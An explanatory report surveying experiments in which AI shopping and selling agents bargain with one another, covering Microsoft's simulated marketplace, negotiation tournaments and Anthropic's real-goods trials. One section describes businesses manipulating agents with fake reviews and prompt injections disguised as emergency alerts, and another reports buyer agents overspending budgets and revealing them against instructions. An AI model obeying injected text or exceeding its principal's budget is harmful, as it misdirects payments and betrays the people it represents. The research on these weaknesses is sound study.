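# What simulated marketplaces and negotiation experiments show about AI assistants dealing with one another

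## How are AI assistants tested against one another?

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a person or firm by searching, sending messages, making offers and paying. Several technology companies offer agents that shop for consumers, and some retailers run agents that help customers choose. Researchers have begun to let such agents buy, sell and bargain with one another, both in simulations and in small markets with real goods. The results bear on worries that people and firms will have to keep paying for faster or stronger agents just to do as well as before, and that those with weaker agents will get worse deals.

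Economists call the person or firm behind an agent its principal. A search engine leaves the user to choose from a list, but an agent asked to find a bicycle for under $100 decides which listings to read, which sellers to write to, what to offer and, if its principal allows it, when to pay. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to want the same qualities in an AI agent as in a human one: enough skill for the task, knowledge of what the principal wants, and faithfulness to it. An experiment on bargaining may test only the skill, but a principal can also do badly through an agent that haggles well for the wrong bicycle.

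### Agents on one side or on both

Most shopping agents today use websites built for people, where they read prices, fill the cart and enter payment details. They can compare many shops, but they learn only what the shops have published. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business that does not list every product configuration on its site. A customer who wants an unlisted one has to telephone, and an agent that only reads the site would not find it.

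In a two-sided agentic market, AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. The buyer's agent can question the seller's agent with very little effort from either principal, and the two can agree on a configuration or price that isn't listed anywhere. Skill at haggling, which makes no difference when prices are fixed, may then decide who gets the better deal. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) makes a similar distinction between agents that visit existing shops, which change where the consumer enters the market, and agents that deal directly with each other, which can change the market's structure.

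In late 2026 even one-sided agent shopping is a tiny part of retail, though it is growing fast. The fraud-prevention company Forter, in *Agentic BFCM* (2026), counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network of merchants in the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. Estimates of the agents' share of all orders vary a good deal:

- Ndidi Oteh, who heads the consultancy Accenture's marketing arm, put it below 1% of US purchases on the two days, as Lichtenberg reported in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026).
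- The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *美国黑五消费* (2026), drawing on Forter's data, gave 0.4% of online transactions.
- Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, arrived at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

The last two figures differ by a factor of about 25, presumably because they cover different shops and count different things as an agent's order. Some larger published figures measure other things. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), for example, reports a 91% rise on Cyber Monday in visits to US retail sites from AI services, whether or not an agent then did the buying. Many people use AI to choose products but not to buy them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites 54% of adults who have used AI for a shopping task and 23% who trust it to handle transactions.

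Few of these orders can have involved a bargaining agent on the seller's side. According to Huxiu, agents placed more than 80% of their orders through the merchant's ordinary web pages. Most of the rest went through a commerce protocol, a standard format for sending orders directly to the shop's systems. The protocol lets an agent bypass the web page, but does not by itself provide a seller's agent to bargain with. Retailers also decide which agents to admit and on what terms. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Home Depot plans to admit agents that identify themselves and their customer, and Walmart designed profiles that let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

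The components needed for agents to deal with each other do exist. *Building Commerce Agents with Claude*, a blueprint released by the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, contains sample code for both a shopping agent and a merchant agent. Different people's agents already meet in a few products, though more often to share something than to sell it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group food order. In the paper's four simulated settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes routine dealing between the agents of different people and organisations as what comes next. The available figures roughly support that description, so the experiments are mostly studies of a market that has yet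 to form.

### Creating value and dividing it

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. The surplus is the $40 gap between these two amounts. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. These gains add up to $40 at any price, so making a deal creates the surplus, and the price determines only how the buyer and seller split it.

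| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Deal at $90 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Deal at $105 | $45 | −$5 | $40 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If a buyer will pay up to $100 and a seller will accept as little as $60, a deal between them creates a surplus of $40. A price of $80 splits the surplus evenly, and a price of $90 moves $10 from the buyer to the seller. If they fail to reach a deal, the whole $40 is lost. The buyer would refuse to pay $105 in person, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions could still agree to it.

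An agent creates value when it closes a sale that would otherwise have fallen through, or when it finds a better match. If a second buyer would pay $130 for the same bicycle, selling to that buyer creates $70 of value instead of $40. Getting the seller $90 instead of $80 creates no value, and trying to may destroy some. If holding out for $90 succeeds four times in five and otherwise ends the talks, the seller gains $24 on average, which beats a certain $20. But the buyer gains only $8 on average, and the expected total drops from $40 to $32. Hard bargaining can therefore benefit the person who orders it while reducing the total gain. A researcher who records only the prices of completed deals will miss the value lost when talks fail.

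### Three kinds of experiment

Researchers test agents against one another by having two agents bargain, by filling a simulated market with many agents, or by having agents trade real goods on behalf of real people.

In a two-agent bargaining test, researchers tell the seller the lowest price it can accept, say $60, and the buyer the highest it can pay, say $100. Neither agent knows the other's limit. They exchange messages and offers until one accepts or they run out of rounds. Because the researchers set both limits, they know the surplus is $40 and can calculate each agent's share from the final price. They can also repeat the sale many times with a different model in one role, then swap the roles, since the role and the order of moves affect the result. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built an early platform for such tests, NegotiationArena, and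 set GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 against one another in several games. In one, the agents negotiated the sale of an object worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. GPT-4 bought it at an average price of 41, gaining nearly the whole surplus, but all four models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Zhu and colleagues used the two-agent design in 2025 to compare stronger and weaker models. The design suits that purpose because only the model has to change between runs. But it leaves out the rest of the market, so an agent that meets a stubborn seller must give in or come away with nothing, while a real shopper could try another seller. A lopsided deal between two agents is therefore good evidence about bargaining skill, but much weaker evidence about what people would pay where sellers compete.

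Simulated markets add competitors. Many agents act for invented customers and many others for invented businesses, and the customers' agents must search for suitable sellers, question them, weigh their proposals and pay. Bansal and colleagues built Magentic Marketplace as such a market because, in their view, earlier studies had examined isolated scenarios and abstract games. The researchers specify what every customer wants and what each purchase is worth to that customer, so they can calculate the best possible result and measure how far the agents fall short of it. In the bicycle example, they could see whether the sale went to the buyer who would pay $130. They can also change the market's rules, such as how many sellers a search returns, or plant a dishonest seller, without harming anyone.

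The drawback of this control is that everyone in the market is invented. An agent receives its customer's wishes as a tidy list, whereas real people leave things out and change their minds. The results also depend on design choices that a commercial marketplace might make differently. A failure in one simulation may come from the agents, the search tool or the rules, so it takes further runs to find the cause.

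Experiments with real goods test whether an agent understood what its principal wanted. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with the company's model Claude for about five minutes about their reading. An agent then traded for each of them with other people's agents. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would get 50%, so the agents had learned some of the participants' preferences from a short chat, but far from all of them. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and less because of how they traded. A bargaining test or a simulation with invented customers could not have produced that finding, because in both the researchers tell the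 agent what its principal wants.

Using real participants creates other difficulties. A researcher can ask a seller for an asking price but cannot observe the lowest price the seller would have accepted, so the surplus, which a bargaining test fixes in advance, has to be estimated. The groups are also small and unusual. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded personal belongings, used 69 volunteers from the company's own staff. These experiments are hard to repeat, too, because each person can take home only one outcome. To get around this, Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times in Project Swap with other models and instructions. Those reruns are simulations, but they use real people's preferences.

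### What would support the two worries

In an arms race, each side gains by outspending the other, but neither ends up much better off when both spend. Suppose that for $5 either party to the bicycle sale can hire a stronger agent, which moves the price by $10 in that party's favor against an ordinary one. If only the seller pays, the price is $90 and the seller nets $25 instead of $20. If the buyer has already paid, the seller nets $15 by paying too and $10 by not paying. The buyer faces the same payoffs, so both pay, the price returns to $80, and each nets $15. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, counts the contest for speed in financial trading as an arms race. To show that one threatens agent markets, researchers would need evidence that an upgrade is profitable against rivals who have not upgraded, and that most of the gain vanishes once they do.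 They would also need to show that better agents do not increase the total surplus by enough to cover their cost. Stronger agents on both sides could increase it by completing deals that would have failed or by finding the $130 buyer.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists worse inequality among the dangers of an economy of agents. The most direct test is to assign stronger and weaker agents at random to people with similar goods and wishes, then compare what the people get. "Stronger" has to mean ranking higher in general ability, because if it meant winning the bargaining, the finding would be true by definition. A clear gap would show that a weaker agent costs the person it represents money. Inequality in society would grow only if weaker agents also went mostly to people who have less to begin with, and continued to do so. A trading experiment cannot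 settle whether that will happen, because it depends on what agents cost and who can get them, and in the experiment the researchers hand them out. A lasting gap opens when one side cannot afford to keep up, whereas an arms race continues only while both sides can.

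## What did Microsoft's simulated marketplace find?

In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market from Microsoft Research, agents shopping for customers nearly always paid the first business that sent them an offer. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could push businesses into an escalating competition to respond fastest. Their experiments also measured how well the agents shopped overall and whether dishonest businesses could mislead them.

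### One purchase, step by step

In this market an assistant agent acts for each customer and a service agent for each business. They all connect to a central server, which runs the search, passes on messages and handles the payments. One of the invented customers, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The market has five kinds of action, which her assistant agent and the restaurants' service agents use between them:

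1. **Search.** The assistant sends a query, and the server returns the names and short descriptions of some businesses.
2. **Message.** The assistant asks some of these businesses about their menu, seating and music, and their service agents reply.
3. **Proposal.** A service agent that wants the order sends an offer listing the items, quantities and prices.
4. **Payment.** The assistant accepts an offer by paying for it.
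5. **Receive.** Agents on both sides use this action throughout to collect whatever has arrived for them.

Only customers' assistants can search, so a business has to wait until an assistant writes to it. Businesses' replies arrive at different times, so an assistant that checks early may find only one offer. It can then pay immediately or check again later.

The invented customers and businesses come in two sets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for contractors who do work such as home improvement. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music at a restaurant or a background-checked crew from a contractor. For each customer, the researchers created three businesses that sell the requested items, set their prices at random, and gave only some of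 them the requested extras.

The researchers ran each experiment five times per model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5; and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b.

### How the market scores a purchase

Each purchase gives the customer a utility, measured in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and extra the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is what a fitting order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the average price is $20, a fitting order is worth $40, and buying it for $18 yields a utility of $22. An incomplete order bought for $15 is worth nothing and yields −$15. Consumer welfare, the study's main measure, is the sum of the utilities of all purchases.

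This formula gives much more weight to meeting the customer's request than to price. Paying $20 instead of $18 reduces the customer's welfare by $2, while choosing a restaurant without live music loses the whole $40 of value. A real customer might still get some value from eating flautas without the music. Consumer welfare also leaves out what the businesses earn, so a discount raises it even though the combined gain to customer and business stays the same.

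### Shopping with good and ordinary search

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules for choosing a business:

- pick at random among the businesses that sell the right items;
- pick the cheapest of those businesses, without checking the extras;
- pick at random among the businesses that meet every requirement.

The best possible result comes from always choosing the cheapest business that meets every requirement. In the larger restaurant market, this gives a total of about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

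Under ordinary search, the assistant writes its own query and gets pages of ten businesses whose menus match its words. With this search, all the proprietary models did better than the two rules that ignore the extras. Results improved under what the researchers call perfect search, where the assistant starts with the three best matches. Some models came close to the best possible total and beat random choice among fully suitable businesses. The paper lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as coming close, while a blog post about the project by Bansal and colleagues lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and both Claude models. Qwen3-14b did badly under both kinds of search, sometimes because it stopped before paying or bought far too much.

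The gap between the two kinds of search suggests that the better models were good at questioning businesses but weaker at finding the right ones to question. The experiment shows that agents can get unpublished information by asking for it, but none of the simple rules represents a person using a good website, so it's less clear how much customers would gain from such agents in practice. If the restaurants published all their prices and extras, an ordinary filter could find the cheapest suitable one without any conversation.

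### Longer lists led to worse purchases

With ordinary search, consumer welfare fell for every model tested when the number of search results increased from 3 to 100, even though an agent can read a long list far faster than a person can. In the larger restaurant market, it fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that allows very little thinking before it acts, so its result probably understates what the model could do.

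Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest exception, sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, yet its total still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Claude Sonnet 4 sent only 10 to 15 messages and often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Contacting too few businesses therefore can't fully explain the decline.

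Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the text an agent has to keep track of and make the first offers to arrive more likely to be bad. An agent that tends to accept early offers would then make more mistakes. They add that the effect may come partly from their own design choices. One such choice is that only three businesses are built around each order. Most of a list of 100 is therefore presumably irrelevant, and the extra results add little except distraction. A longer list might be more useful in a market where dozens of sellers could meet the request.

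### Dishonest businesses

A business in this market writes its own description, and the assistant agents read it in their search results. To see whether a dishonest description could win orders, the researchers compared an honest one with five kinds of manipulation:

- false awards and certifications;
- invented reviews and claims of popularity;
- false warnings that competitors are unsafe;
- a basic prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent will mistake it for an instruction, in this case to choose the business;
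- a stronger prompt injection, which posed as an emergency alert and invented scandals about competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, except against the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a chart caption in the blog post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b did much worse, sending all their payments to the dishonest business under prompt injection. Even false credentials and invented reviews won it extra payments from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Qwen3-14b completed too few purchases for its results to show much.

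These results show whether a tactic diverts payments, but not how much worse a deal an agent will accept because of it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more a seller can charge after adding a marketing cue and still be chosen by the agent. The agents responded to some cues and not others. This pattern differed from people's and was only partly shared across models. A seller would therefore need to know which model it was dealing with to choose the most effective cue.

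### Why the first offer won

The researchers also recorded whether each assistant agent paid for the first, second or third offer it received. The table combines figures from the blog post with the paper's figures for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the preference for the first offer was weakest.

| Model | Took the first offer | Took the third offer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | none |
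| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 6.7% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 (contractors) | 60% | 13.3% | 4.5 |

The abstract describes these results as "10-30x advantages for response speed over quality". That range doesn't cover GPT-4.1, whose ratio was 4.5. The top of the range is also hard to explain. Every share in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases. With 15 purchases, the highest ratio possible is 14 to 1, because at least one purchase must go to the third offer for there to be a ratio. If one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's purchases had gone to the third offer instead of the first, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. The experiment is good evidence that these models strongly favored the first offer, but it gives only a rough idea of how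 strongly.

Being first in the search results mattered much less. In a separate test, the researchers listed three identical businesses and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b chose the last business 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors. The leading models therefore seem to have stopped looking once they had an offer they could accept, rather than simply preferring whatever came first.

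Stopping early hurt the customers only if another offer was better than the one they accepted. Bansal and colleagues call the three businesses identical in the test of list position, but they don't say whether this was also true in the test of offers. If the offers were identical, waiting would only have delayed the meal. If they differed, the customer's loss would be the gap between the accepted offer and the best one, but they don't report that gap.

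Neither test set a quick, poor offer against a slower, better one. When Bansal said in a talk about the project that "speed beats quality", he was inferring what would happen in a real market from how the agents behaved in the simulated one. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes a situation in which stopping early would be sensible. In its model, every product that meets a customer's needs is worth the same to that customer. If prices are also the same, a customer who has found one suitable product gains nothing by looking for another.

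Other results from Magentic Marketplace suggest that how much stopping early hurts the customer varies. Under perfect search, several models came close to the best possible total, so the offers they accepted can't have been much worse than the best available. When the list of businesses is long and most are unsuitable, the first offer is more likely to be bad, and if the assistant accepts it, the customer could lose the full value of the order.

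The market was also static, meaning no agent learned from earlier purchases. A customer who got a poor meal could not avoid the same restaurant next time, and a restaurant could not build a good reputation. No business spent anything on replying faster, either. Whether real businesses would compete to reply faster depends on what the extra speed costs and how long agents keep rewarding it.

### Newer models and possible fixes

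All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. Microsoft has published the code, and its documentation page *run* gives a single command that starts a simulation. Still, no one seems to have published a rerun of the first-offer test with models from 2026, though several newer studies have examined related behavior.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels shown side by side, and gave them each choice in both orders. Five small or older models picked the first hotel listed between 88% and 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, based their choices enough on the hotels themselves for Kireyev to study their preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published a month later, still found a strong bias toward the first option among shopping agents, so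 some newer models still have the problem. Kireyev's models also had an easier task, because they chose from a complete list and didn't have to decide whether to wait for more offers.

*SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up the Microsoft group published in May 2026, looked at how hard agents bargain once they have an offer. In one of its two tasks, a buyer's agent negotiates with a single seller, whose opening price is always above the most the buyer would pay. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of these negotiations, neither gathering information nor pressing for a better price. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually did both, but still got a poor deal in roughly 90% of cases. Every model's average outcome was at or near zero on a scale where zero means the seller gets the entire surplus. In the earlier bicycle example, that would mean paying nearly $100 for a bicycle the seller would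 have sold for $60. The newer models apparently now bargain before accepting an offer, though the buyer gains little from it. With only one seller, the task can't show whether they would now wait to compare offers from several.

A simple fix would be for the marketplace to hold back offers until several have arrived, or for the customer to tell the agent to collect three before paying. Nobody seems to have published a test of either in Magentic Marketplace. Kireyev's results give some reason to expect an improvement, since most of the models he tested did weigh the options when they could see them together. But they weighed them very differently, so an agent that compares offers may still choose one its customer would not have wanted. On the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms for an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini for $393.

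General instructions to work harder for the customer helped only a little. When Microsoft told the agents to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome, GPT-5.4's score in the price negotiation rose by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1's score barely changed.

Training may help more. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many practice attempts, to train a seller's agent that faces three buyers at once. The researchers made all the buyers open with similar low bids, which revealed almost nothing about their budgets. In one example, the untrained agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never approached another whose budget was much larger. The trained agent quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three, watched how they responded, and held out until the buyer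 with the largest budget offered $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the available surplus, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent.

In that example, a seller settles too soon on the most promising bid, which is a slightly different mistake from a buyer taking the earliest offer. A similar fix could work for both, since each agent needs to find out what else is available before committing. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train small models on tasks that include a version of Microsoft's price negotiation. Researchers would still have to test the trained agents in a market with several sellers, where the best offer arrives late, to show that such training corrects first-proposal bias.

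## Do stronger agents get better deals from weaker ones?

In most experiments, stronger agents get better deals from weaker ones, whether they are buying or selling. The gain ranges from a percent or two of the price to most of the surplus. However, models that rank higher in general ability don't always bargain better.

### Nine models haggling over electronics, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain as both buyer and seller against every other model and against themselves. They collected 100 real products, from electronic devices to real estate, and sampled 50 for the tests. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave the wholesale cost only to the seller and the budget only to the buyer. The buyer made the first offer, and bargaining could last up to 30 rounds.

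The experiment tested each product with five buyer budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, so a sensible agent would walk away.

The main measure was the price reduction rate, the discount the buyer's agent obtains as a share of the retail price:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

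Buying a $1,000 phone for $900 is a price reduction of 10%. A larger reduction is better for the buyer and worse for the seller, so it can be used to score both agents. On this measure, OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much a weak agent costs its principal by comparing a baseline of two DeepSeek-R1 agents with pairs in which a weaker model replaced one of them.

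| Buyer | Seller | Price reduction rate | Average price against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | about 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | about 8% lower |
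| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | about 7% lower |

A buyer's loss of 2% is large relative to the discount that two strong agents settled on, which was only 6.1%. GPT-3.5 gave up half of that discount. Zhu and colleagues describe the seller's losses as lost profit, but the percentages are falls in the price received, so the proportion of profit lost is larger. If a seller paid $80 for an item, selling it for $86 instead of $100 cuts its profit from $20 to $6.

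The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. With a GPT-3.5 seller, the discounts that the best and worst buyers obtained differed by only 2.6 percentage points, apparently because GPT-3.5 conceded to almost every buyer. With a GPT-3.5 buyer, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points.

The table's results are somewhat circular, because Zhu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model partly for how well it had bargained. In a separate test that avoids this problem, they set six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions generally got better prices in both roles.

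The dollar figures need more caution. They rest on 39 negotiations that every pairing in the comparison completed, so they leave out losses from failed talks. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the result and phones hardly count. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, since sellers rarely publish them. The agents bargained only over price, so one side's gain was always the other's loss, and the experiment couldn't measure whether a stronger agent would find its principal a better product.

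A seller's total profit depends heavily on how many deals it closes, as well as on the prices it gets. The o3 agent got excellent prices but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's, because it combined good prices with a reasonable number of sales.

### Buyers that broke their budgets

Some agents exceeded their principal's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. General strength doesn't fully explain these rates, since the small GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.4%, while o3 reached 2.7%. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives an example from the study. A buyer had $500 for an iPhone that retailed at $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. The agent did fairly well by the price reduction rate, even though it spent $400 more than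 the buyer had.

Every model stayed within budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, but some buyers with generous budgets paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked about the budget early, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller then raised its price toward that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

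Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that well-funded agents settle too early. But part of the gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

### The Yale tournament

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a larger tournament at Yale with five models. Each model negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. This appears to be the study that Yale publicized in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

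The researchers drew the goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings and set a secret price limit for each side. The seller posted a price first, and the talks lasted up to ten rounds. Agents made binding offers through a command separate from their chat messages. This removed a source of error in the earlier study, where GPT-4o read the conversation and judged whether the two agents had agreed.

The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in completed deals, and then its share if failed talks count as zero.

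| Model | As buyer | As seller | As buyer, with failures | As seller, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

When selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 kept 88.4% of the surplus, compared with 67.7% when selling to another o3. In the earlier bicycle example, those shares mean prices of about $95 and $87. Flash's share ranged from 17% where the buyer's limit was lowest to 30% where it was highest, while the o3 buyers got between 44% and 50% throughout.

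As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the other models. It then made larger concessions than they did, so it lost few sales despite the high opening. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but still had the lowest deal rate in the tournament, 86.4%, while o3 had the highest, 98%.

In 200 of the 600 listings, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. An o3 buyer talked a GPT-4.1 seller into such a deal 11.5% of the time and a Flash seller 9.5% of the time, and the seller nearly always took the loss. Stronger sellers almost never agreed to one.

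The two studies disagree on some points. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, o3 closed few deals, and the choice of buyer's model hardly mattered against a weak seller. In Bergemann and colleagues' Yale tournament, the best and worst buyers were 23 points apart, almost as much as the 27 points between sellers. Differences in set-up could explain this. Bergemann and colleagues gave all the agents expert advice on making offers and concessions, while Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions simple. The Yale sellers also moved first. A model's rank in one bargaining test is therefore only a rough guide to its rank in another.

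### Real belongings in Project Deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal in December 2025 and published the results the following April. Claude interviewed 69 employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system without asking the employees for approval.

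Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one copy, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which copy it was after completing a survey about all four.

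Random assignment makes this the most direct evidence on what a weaker agent costs a real person:

- In the mixed markets, people completed 2.07 more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent.
- Across all four markets, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average.
- As a buyer, an Opus agent paid $2.45 less for the same item.

The median price was $12, so the price effects are about a fifth of a typical sale price. Each person in the real market took part in about five deals, counting sales and purchases, so differences of this size would add up to roughly $14 per person. Individual cases varied more. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

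The price estimates use only the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, out of more than 500 listed, so they could be biased by which items sold. If Opus sellers had held out for high prices and often failed to sell, the estimates would leave out those failures and overstate how well they did. There is little sign of that, since items with an Opus seller were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, though the difference was not statistically significant. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this comparison is cruder because the two averages may cover different goods.

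The extra deals also may not be a gain for the market as a whole. Opus and Haiku agents were competing for the same items, so Haiku users might otherwise have made some of the extra deals that Opus users made.

### Whether people noticed

Anthropic reports that the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being even. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

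People may have noticed some bad deals despite those averages. If the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, a Haiku agent that sold for too little would pull the average one way and one that paid too much would pull it the other way. Haiku could then average close to 4 even if people recognized every bad deal.

Survey participants also ranked their whole set of purchases and sales from each market. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred the Opus result, which is weak evidence that people noticed the difference. If nobody had a real preference, 17 or more would still choose Opus about one time in six by chance. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so the result can't distinguish complete indifference from a clear preference for the stronger agent.

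It is still plausible that ordinary shoppers would not notice a worse deal. Unlike the participants, who could compare four outcomes side by side, they see only one, so someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

### When the bigger model does no better

Some results fit less well with the idea that stronger agents get better deals from weaker ones. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a set of nine bargaining settings. In some, the seller has a monopoly, has a bad reputation or offers payment by installments, and in most of the nine, the agents may deceive each other. The score for a buyer's agent combines its share of the surplus, how far it brought down the opening price, and how closely the product matched what the buyer wanted. The researchers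 weighted these parts to fit the choices of survey participants who compared pairs of negotiations. A failed negotiation scores zero.

With a standard prompt that told the agents to reason before acting, GPT-4o averaged 1.25, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 1.24, and the older GPT-3.5 about 1.26. Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly better than the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.38 against 1.04. So size seemed to help the Gemini models but not the GPT models.

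Results were similarly mixed when newer models bought from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. For single products, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.87, about the same as GPT-5.1 and well above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.46. Two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, both scored about 1.3. When the buyer could choose among several products, the larger of the two scored higher, 1.27 to 0.99.

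The results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because the score rewards closing a deal and getting the right product as well as a low price. GPT-3.5 closed 88.5% of its negotiations and GPT-4o closed 83.9%. An agent that concedes easily can make up some of what it loses on price by closing more deals.

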